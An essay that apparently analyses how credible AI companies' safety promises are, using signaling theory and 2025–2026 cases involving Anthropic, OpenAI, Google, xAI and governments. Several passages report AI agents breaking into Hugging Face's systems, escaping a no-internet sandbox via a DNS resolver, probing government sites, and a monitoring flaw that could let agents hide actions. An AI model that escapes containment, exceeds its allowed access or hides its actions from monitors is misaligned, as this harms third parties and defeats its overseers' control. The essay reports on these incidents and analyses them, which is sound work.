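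GovAI's Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise negatively, but became more favorable. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They compare three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it but using its escape clause when a pause came due, or dropping it openly and publishing more about the risks. They prefer the third. Open withdrawal also gives receivers better information than a promise the company does not intend to keep, because they can stop relying on the promise and take their own precautions.

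Dropping the promise did Anthropic little commercial harm, as far as outsiders can tell. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, less than nine months later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. But Nolan connects the anger mainly to the company's work on AI that builds better AI, so these events are weak evidence that Anthropic was penalized for breaking its promise.

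A company can break a promise without much penalty if its audience still prefers it to the alternatives. Anthropic's penalty was small partly because unhappy staff and customers had no obviously safer company to go to. It still came first in the July 2026 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, although its overall grade was only a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

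Investors may also be less hostile to caution than Anthropic's argument implied. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement, and six weeks is much shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling even this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

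The greatest damage may be to the credibility of Anthropic's future promises. Habryka and Mowshowitz now object when its staff say the company is "committed" to something, and want them to say it "intends" to do it. Amodei has said that the company will try a 14-day wait before using a model that advances the frontier to help build the next one, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of development. Receivers who remember February 2026 have good reason to give these newer pledges less weight than they gave the original promise.

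### Other companies

The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and described the changes as "moving the goalposts". The seven reviewers share the institute's concern about advanced AI, and they relied largely on public documents. If they are right, though, breaking a promise would do less damage to any one company, because an audience can't easily single it out for doing what its main rivals have done.

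Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three alleged breaches recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Each involved a different weakness.

OpenAI's safety framework led to a dispute over when its safeguards were required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the text unambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

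Outsiders could not see what Google had released. In the same month, the company updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later said that Google had carried out additional ones. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project took this as a sign that users had been running a new model all along.

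The xAI case is the most instructive because the trigger was a number that anyone could check. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49 percent, just under the limit. The trigger was clear and the breach was visible, but they achieved little because no audience was willing to seriously punish the company.

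### When the law supplies the penalty

A law can give an observer the power to demand documents and make it an official's job to act on a breach, even when customers do not care. The law's wording determines what it punishes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can therefore punish a company for breaking its own published rules or lying about them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's revenue, reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

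SB 53 does not stop companies from writing weak rules. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore bound Anthropic only to vague promises and left its detailed ones voluntary. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general could not have punished Anthropic for removing its pause promise the way it did.

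The European Union's penalties are much larger. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a framework, assess serious risks and report to the European Commission's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and following the code is one way to show compliance with it. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also demand information and evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's account. It can punish a company for failing to manage serious risks even if the company never promised to manage them, so companies gain much less by rewriting their promises.

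Stricter standards have drawbacks too. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe specific safeguards, because AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best ones. Karnofsky's account of rules that were hard to meet and distracted from other work partly supports this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nonetheless calls for more legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limit how fast AI improves itself. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove the company's main reason for abandoning its own promise.

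The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish deception under a general consumer protection law, so it does not need a statute on AI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can act if a company tells customers that it runs a test that it does not run, because that is a false statement about the present. A broken promise about the future is harder to punish, and an openly announced withdrawal is harder still, because the agency would have to show that the company misled people when it made the promise or while the promise was in place.

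The FTC could make later promises stronger. It often settles cases with an order that lasts for many years, and a company that violates the order faces civil penalties. If such an order included a company's voluntary promise, the promise would become expensive to break, and the company could not change it alone. But the threat of an inquiry may also lead companies to promise nothing specific, since that is the safest advice their lawyers can give.

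California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, depends less on promises. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A court could make OpenAI pay for the harm even if it had never published a safety framework. The threat of such a suit discourages carelessness in every developer, but the suit itself can come only after harm that someone can trace to the company, which would be too late for the worst risks.

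### Handing the decision to someone else

A sender can also tie its hands without a penalty, by giving the decision to a body that would gain nothing from a breach. If independent trustees have to approve a release, the company's temptation of 6 no longer matters, provided the trustees have the information to judge, the authority to refuse, and protection against being replaced or overruled.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known example. *Fortune* reported in October 2026, based on the company's filing to go public, that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. This structure gives the Trust power over who runs Anthropic and keeps ordinary shareholders from taking that power away. But it can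 be amended, so receivers also have to consider who would agree to an amendment and under what pressure.

The Trust has less power over the safety policy itself. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees cannot veto a rewrite. The Trust did not prevent the board from removing the pause promise in version 3.0, though the trustees may have agreed with the removal. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund describe a stronger power, under which the Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of competitors. This gives the trustees a say in one of the situations where the temptation to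 go ahead is greatest.

Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust will use its powers, given its membership and Anthropic's past actions. An independent body also ties a company's hands only if the company cannot ignore or abolish it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, credits Demis Hassabis with turning down higher offers for DeepMind in favor of Google and a promised ethics board, but says that Google then did not keep the promise.

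### Governments and military AI

Governments that make promises about military AI face even weaker enforcement, because the systems are secret and the parties with the most reason to object are often those governments' adversaries.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the department to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before the department develops them and again before it uses them, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it leaves the department to decide what level of judgment is appropriate. An adversary would therefore struggle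 to say what counts as a breach, and would find it even harder to prove one, because a drone that waits for a human decision can look exactly like one that does not.

Congress is the most plausible enforcer. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, so it cannot keep a change secret for long. Legislators can hold hearings or withhold money, but a member of Congress who believes that China is building similar weapons has little to gain from punishing the department for moving too fast, and foreign governments have no vote. The directive's reviews probably do more to prevent accidents inside the American military than to reassure anyone outside it.

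Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons are clearer. The United States, Britain and France stated in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But nuclear command systems are closely guarded secrets, so outsiders could not verify compliance. Voters might punish a leader who had handed the decision to a machine, but they would probably learn of it only after a disaster. A later leader may also avoid this penalty by saying that they did not make the pledge.

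These pledges may still be believable because leaders rarely want to give up control over nuclear weapons, and they need no penalty to make them do what they already prefer. The exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation in that case. A rival should therefore trust the pledge least when a state feels most vulnerable to a first strike, and no audience is likely to change that state's decision.

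The United States also sponsored a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which is not legally binding and which dozens of countries have endorsed. The version published in February 2023 called on states to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that countries endorsed that November omitted this. Specialists noticed the change, and a government that objected could have refused to sign, but the sponsors suffered no obvious political damage for removing arguably the most specific promise in the text.

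Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. According to *The Next Web*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that skips a test can say that testing was not appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more specific, so a signer that concealed an incident would be exposed if the incident became public. Other signers could then criticize it or exclude it from future alerts, but if they excluded it, they would lose its information about incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company under pressure could also point to competitors that never made the promise.

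## Sinking costs in practice: money spent and revenue given up

A sender that sinks a cost has already paid it by the time the receiver decides whether to believe the signal. The signal therefore avoids two weaknesses of public promises, which are that it may be unclear when they apply and that audiences may forgive the sender for breaking them. The receiver must still judge whether a careless sender would have paid the same cost.

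In the delay example, both developers gained the same from being trusted, so only a difference in cost could distinguish them. A sunk cost can also help the receiver distinguish senders if a careless sender gains less from being believed than a careful one does.

Economists call it burning money when a sender makes a payment that would cost every sender the same amount. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts this with Spence's signals, whose cost varies with the sender's type. Burned money can separate careful developers from careless ones only if the careful ones gain more from being trusted. With AI promises, careless developers often gain more, because they can profit from breaking the promise as well as from being trusted.

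However, an honest company may keep outsiders' trust for longer. Suppose that trust is worth 3 a year to any developer. A careful developer keeps it for ten years and gains 30. A careless one breaks its word, gains 6 from the breach, and loses the trust after two years when outsiders find out, for a total of 12. Burning 20 at the start would be worthwhile only for the careful developer. Economists have used similar reasoning to explain why companies buy expensive advertisements that contain no information. Only the maker of a good product expects enough repeat customers to cover the expense. But if the breach stayed hidden for eight years, the careless developer would also gain 30, and burning money could no longer separate the two.

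### Why a large safety budget proves little

Suppose a company spends $300 million a year on safety research, and the resulting reputation for care brings in $500 million a year from cautious customers. The spending is profitable whatever the company privately thinks about safety. A rich company can also afford it more easily, since $300 million is 1.5 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue but 30 percent for one with $1 billion. A receiver who compared their safety budgets would learn which company is richer, but that company could still be careless about safety.

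Much safety work also improves the product, so its net cost is lower than the amount budgeted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's current alignment work, which includes training models to be more honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting flaws in how their work is graded. Customers want both, since a business that pays an AI agent to write software does not want it to fake the test results. If $200 million of a $300 million safety budget would have paid for itself in better products, a company has sunk only $100 million.

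Moving people can be more revealing than hiring them, because the company gives up the work they were doing before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. The move probably delayed some features. But a developer's models are its most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit would also want to protect them from thieves.

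### Do states burn money at all?

Governments seem to rarely sink costs just to signal resolve. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, collected the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that a state willing to fight usually has better ways to use the same resources. It can improve its chances of winning, which they call balance tilting, or it can incur some of the costs of war in advance.

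Fearon's crisis game shows why these options are attractive. If the defender burns 10, its threshold for fighting stays at 40. If it spends the 10 on weapons that raise its chance of winning from 50 to 62.5 percent, the threshold falls to 32. If it uses the 10 to pay half the costs of the war in advance, perhaps by moving supplies to the front, the threshold falls to 20. The challenger sees the defender spend 10 in each case, but buying weapons or paying in advance also makes the defender more willing to fight.

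Altman and Quek conclude that balance tilting and advance payment plausibly explain much of what states do in peacetime, crises and war. They searched cases that scholars had picked to illustrate sunk costs, so their results cannot show how often states burn money in general. But if even these cases are doubtful, pure cases are probably rare.

The argument about sinking costs applies less neatly to promises of restraint. A state that spends on better weapons shows resolve but also becomes more threatening, which undermines any effort to reassure a rival. The idea of paying in advance still applies, because a developer that builds strong safeguards now will find it cheaper to keep a promise of careful release later. This spending comes close to a reducible cost.

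The remaining pure sunk costs in AI are mostly revenue that a company declines to earn. It can keep a finished model off the market, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude in 2022, or turn customers away. In a public statement on February 26, 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic cannot get those sales back. But the decision was also useful to a company that sold to the US government and wanted to slow its Chinese competitors, so a less principled developer might have made it too.

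### What is sunk in licenses and laboratories

CSET's two main examples of sunk costs in AI are licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, and large investments in testing and evaluation infrastructure. Each combines several kinds of cost, and the sunk part is smaller than it appears.

The costs of using licensing as a signal depend on who sends it. If a government requires licenses to show other countries that it is careful, companies pay most of the costs. The government's own sunk costs are the effort of passing the law and setting up an agency, and any political support it loses in the industry. Its installment costs are slower growth and the agency's salaries, which end if a later government repeals the law. For a company that obtains a license, the application fee and staff time are sunk costs, yearly audits are installment costs, and the threat of losing the license ties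 its hands.

A careless government may also want licensing for other reasons. China has required companies to register certain recommendation algorithms since 2022, particularly those able to influence public opinion. The registry gives officials information about powerful systems, but a government that cared only about controlling speech would want it as well. A large company may welcome a licensing rule that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Foreign rivals also need to check which systems a law covers. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a foreign general can learn almost nothing from it about how European armies will use AI.

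For testing infrastructure, the sunk cost is the price minus whatever the sender could recover by using or selling the assets elsewhere. Suppose a company opens a test center for $100 million. It spends $70 million on AI chips, which would still be worth $60 million for training models. The building costs $20 million and would sell for $10 million. The remaining $10 million goes on simulated environments that are useless for anything else. The company has sunk $30 million, so citing $100 million in a press release would overstate the signal more than threefold. If the company later moves the chips to training, the building will remain but the center will do very little testing.

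Building a military test range is also an ambiguous signal, because armies test autonomous weapons both to keep them under control and to help them hit more targets. A rival may reasonably see a new range as an attempt to tilt the military balance.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause began in late July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and lasted two weeks. In its August 18 statement, OpenAI also gave as a reason preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

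The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to earn rewards) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI therefore gave up research time without interrupting its existing sales, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) indicates that it postponed some future sales.

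On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that this was the first such escape OpenAI had acknowledged since announcing its new safeguards in August. The company stopped training again until it had closed the gap and tested its defenses. In those tests, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

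The company wrote in August that meeting its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not publish a figure. The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. Losing that time matters in a race where the leaders are a few months apart, but a company could hope to make it up.

A careless company would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, and more such attacks would have brought lawsuits and perhaps new laws. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars, and investors dislike that kind of liability. The second halt came only hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).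 It is also hard to repair a containment system while powerful agents are running inside it.

Suppose 95 percent of careful developers and 80 percent of careless ones would have paused in these circumstances. A receiver who began with even odds that OpenAI is careful should then raise that estimate to about 54 percent. Keeping the largest run on hold after the two weeks is somewhat better evidence, because a company that only wanted to calm the public could have restarted everything at once.

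More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. If they were right, the pauses revealed more about what the staff would tolerate than about what the executives wanted. That information would still be useful to a receiver as long as the same staff stayed and kept their influence.

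A pause before any accident would have been a much stronger signal of caution, since a careless company has little reason to stop when nothing has gone wrong. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked for the next one to come "proactively".

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is stronger evidence because the company could easily have avoided the cost. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and awarded similar ones to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to "any lawful use" and set a February 27 deadline.

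Amodei refused in the February 26 statement that also mentioned the Chinese customers. He wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force the company to drop its limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Anthropic sued on March 9. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated in a court declaration that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars.

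The early court rulings were mixed. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under a different law while it considered the case, so the department could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts at that point.

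Receivers should judge the refusal by the losses Anthropic expected when it made the decision, which may have been much smaller than the ones it later described in court. The agreement was worth at most 1 percent of a year's revenue. The label could do far more damage, but Anthropic could not be sure that the government would apply it. If the company expected to lose the $200 million agreement and saw a 20 percent chance of losing another $3 billion, its expected loss was $800 million. Rao also had reason to stress the damage, since he was asking a judge to stop it.

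The refusal had rewards too. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States within days, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. A cynical company might have hoped for some of this, but refusing for that reason would have been a reckless gamble, and an easier option was available. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that allowed all lawful uses, and OpenAI said the contract protected limits similar to Anthropic's.

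If 60 percent of companies that cared about these limits would have refused, and 10 percent of companies that did not care would also have refused, a receiver who started with even odds should now be about 86 percent confident that Anthropic cared. That confidence should extend only to the two uses in dispute. On February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause dangerous training. The two decisions don't contradict each other, but a receiver who took the refusal as proof of general caution would have been wrong about the pause.

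Different audiences also learned different things. Employees and customers saw the company accept a serious risk to keep a specific limit. The department learned that Anthropic would not give in to threats, so the company was signaling resolve to its own government. China's government had little reason to feel reassured. Amodei's statement supported most military uses of AI, including partially autonomous weapons, and objected to fully autonomous ones largely because current models were not reliable enough. The US military could also turn to other suppliers. A Chinese official may have learned more about Washington, which was willing to punish an American company for keeping the kind of limit that would reassure a rival.

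### When the cost tells outsiders little

Senders can make a small cost look large by choosing what to compare it with. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If that activity accounted for 10 percent of the company's computing, the monitoring would add only 2 percent to the total. Small costs may not persuade anyone. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs made a threat more credible only when they were high.

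Other costs are large, but outsiders can't see them. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's position that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Whatever the pause cost Anthropic, that cost could not have influenced anyone before the announcement. Rivals can't see a training run stop, so they depend on the sender to tell them that it has paused and for how long. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI did not at first say when its own slowdown had begun.

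Independent inspectors can help, but only with what they can check. METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but that the two organizations had not verified this. An outsider could therefore know that the company had spent heavily on security without knowing whether the spending had worked.

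Even a large and visible cost may be weak evidence of what the sender will do next. Yoder warns that rising states may behave well only while they are weak, and the warning also applies to companies under pressure. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused, lawmakers were watching and both companies were preparing to sell shares, so a receiver can learn little from those weeks about how they will behave in calmer times.

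A delay can also make later caution harder. Money already spent should not affect a company's next decision, but lost time changes its position in the race. A developer that is three months ahead of its nearest rival loses half its lead if it pauses for six weeks while the rival continues. The next time its safeguards fall behind, another six-week pause would eliminate the rest of its lead, so it would have a stronger reason not to pause.

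## Installment costs: commitments paid for over time

Installment costs fall due after a signal is sent, and the sender owes them whether or not it keeps its word. In Quek's definition, they may be a single later payment or a series with no set end. A company that promises to fund safety research or host outside testers takes on a cost every year, whereas a pause in training delays it once, by a few weeks. An ally that hosts an American nuclear base can see what the United States has already spent on building it, but has to judge how long the United States will keep paying for guards and upkeep.

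An installment cost can influence a receiver before the sender has incurred much of it. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba on October 22, 1962, he warned Americans of many months of sacrifice, and his brother Robert thought the blockade could last that long. Quek counts the expected cost and danger of keeping the ships in place as part of the signal. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles six days later, so the United States never bore most of those costs. The blockade was only one of several signals, and Quek doubts that it was enough by itself.

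### Payments a sender can stop

Some installments are inescapable. A government may be unable to dismantle a base quickly, or closing it may cost more than running it. Quek notes that bringing nuclear weapons home may not be much cheaper than sending them abroad was. An AI company would be in a similar position if it built a monitoring system so deeply into its products that removing it would cost more than keeping it.

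Most AI commitments are easier to stop. Suppose a developer agrees to host outside testers for four years. The testers cost a careful developer 5 a year and a careless one 9, because they find more faults in the careless developer's models and delay more of its releases. Either developer would gain 25 from being trusted as soon as it signed. Hosting the testers for all four years would cost the careful developer 20 and the careless one 36, so only the careful one should sign. But if a developer can send the testers away whenever it likes, the careless one can sign, gain the 25, and stop after the first year at a cost of 9. It ends up 16 ahead, while the careful developer, which hosts the testers for all four years, ends up 5 ahead.

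A penalty of 30 for stopping early would solve this. The careless developer would then lose at least 30 whether it stopped or kept paying, so it would not sign. The careful developer would never incur the penalty. Such a penalty is a tied-hands cost, and Quek concludes that stoppable installments may need one, especially when the temptation to stop is strong. It could be a cancellation fee in a contract, or the anger of customers who notice the testers have gone.

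The receiver could also extend its trust in installments. If trust is worth 6.25 in each year that the testers stay, and nothing once they leave, the careless developer would give up 9 a year to gain 6.25, so it has no reason to sign, even without a penalty. A regulator that renews licenses every year can use this method. A rival that slows its own research in return for the promise cannot do this, because it will not get the lost time back.

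Quek sketches a model in which the sender keeps paying until the receiver has learned the sender's type, and then stops. Stopping may do no harm if the payments were only a signal. But safety spending also reduces risk, so a developer that cuts it after gaining everyone's trust makes its models less safe.

### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* cites Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an example of an installment cost. Anthropic had a working version of the model in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report defines installment costs in this passage as "fixed costs that cannot be offset over time" and credits Anthropic with "absorbing potential future revenue losses".

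That definition leaves out timing. In Quek's table, timing is the only difference between installment costs and sunk costs, because a sender can't offset either one. CSET's own summary of the report includes timing.

Whether the delay was an installment cost or a sunk cost depends on when the receiver learned of it. When Anthropic decided to wait, the losses were still to come, and it could have stopped them at any time by releasing the model. If it had announced the decision then, outsiders would have seen a stoppable installment cost. But Anthropic explained the delay publicly in March 2023, the month it released Claude. It had already lost the revenue from the previous months, so for most outsiders the delay was a sunk cost.

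CSET's label fits one part of the loss better. Some people who started using ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022 presumably stayed with it. Anthropic would have kept losing revenue from them after March 2023, and could not have stopped the losses by changing its policy. But it could compete for those customers, so the size of this continuing loss is hard to estimate.

Whether the delay is classed as a sunk cost or an installment cost affects what a receiver should expect next. Anthropic had already incurred the cost of the delay, so receivers did not have to predict whether it would. But the delay did not commit the company to hold back any later model, and a receiver who treated it as an installment cost might have expected more restraint than Anthropic had promised.

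### What future payments are worth today

A receiver should give a promised future cost less weight than the same cost incurred today. Quek describes two discounts that apply to future costs. The time discount reflects that a cost next year hurts the sender less than a cost now, and the commitment discount reflects that the sender may never incur the cost.

The careful developer is due to pay 5 a year for four years, starting a year from now. The receiver discounts future costs by 10 percent a year. It also thinks the payments have an 80 percent chance of continuing each year and will not resume once they stop.

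| Year | Promised payment | Chance that the sender is still paying | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 3.64 |
| 2 | 5 | 64% | 2.64 |
| 3 | 5 | 51% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 5 | 41% | 1.40 |
| Total | 20 | | 9.60 |

The promised payments total 20 but are worth only about 9.6 today, slightly less than a sunk cost of 10. The time discount alone would reduce their value to 15.8, and the risk that the payments will stop accounts for the rest of the reduction. If a cancellation fee raised the yearly chance of payment to 95 percent, the same promise would be worth about 14.

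The receiver should also revise that chance as payments arrive. Suppose the 80 percent is an average of careful developers, who have a 95 percent chance of continuing each year, and careless ones, who have a 65 percent chance. A receiver who starts with even odds that the developer is careful should be 68 percent confident of it after two payments and 82 percent confident after four. Senders usually most want to be believed when they announce a commitment, but an installment signal is weakest then because no payments have arrived.

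People may not discount future costs at a constant rate. Quek cites research suggesting that they discount sharply over the first few periods and more slowly after that. Other research finds that people think about the distant future in abstract terms and overlook awkward details, so a long schedule of installments may make both sides too optimistic. In Quek's own experiments, installment costs had only a weak effect on credibility.

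### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Computing power was scarce, and every chip the researchers used was unavailable for OpenAI's products. If OpenAI had kept providing the compute, it would have shown that it was willing to give up something valuable for safety.

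OpenAI apparently gave the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever much less computing power than it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20 percent. Managers set the team's budget every quarter and routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public account supports them, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

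It is still hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. Under the last reading, a team that had received almost nothing after ten months was still on schedule.

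A schedule that leaves most of the payment until late is also worth less to a receiver. With the discounts used above, 20 units are worth 9.6 today if paid in equal parts, but only 6.4 if the sender pays 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth.

OpenAI also didn't specify which teams would receive the computing power. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but dedicated the 20 percent to the problem as a whole and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their computing power toward the total. This is a reasonable way to organize research, but outsiders couldn't tell from the new team's budget alone whether OpenAI kept its promise, and they had no figure for the other teams.

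The promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, 5 percent of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 percent of its capacity by the fourth year. But the team needed the chips early, when they were scarcest.

Commitments paid for over time often fail this way. A company that underfunds a team can describe each poor quarter as a delay. Nobody has to decide to break the promise, and critics have no single event to point to, as they would if the company released a model it had promised to hold back. At OpenAI, employees who could see the shortfall also had a reason to keep quiet, because departing staff had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it. After these terms became public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,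 said the company had never enforced them and would change them.

OpenAI could have made a promise that was much harder to abandon quietly by pledging a stated number of chip-hours every quarter to an outside research institute and publishing the schedule. If OpenAI had then delivered less than it promised in any quarter, the institute would have known at once, and known by how much. The institute might have tolerated a small shortfall to avoid offending OpenAI, but anyone with the schedule could have asked it how many chip-hours it had received.

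### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the promise to pause, also introduced a recurring cost that outsiders can observe. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out what the company's models can do, what safeguards it has in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic published the first report, which was more than 100 pages long, in February 2026 and another in August. Readers of the August report could therefore expect the next by February 2027.

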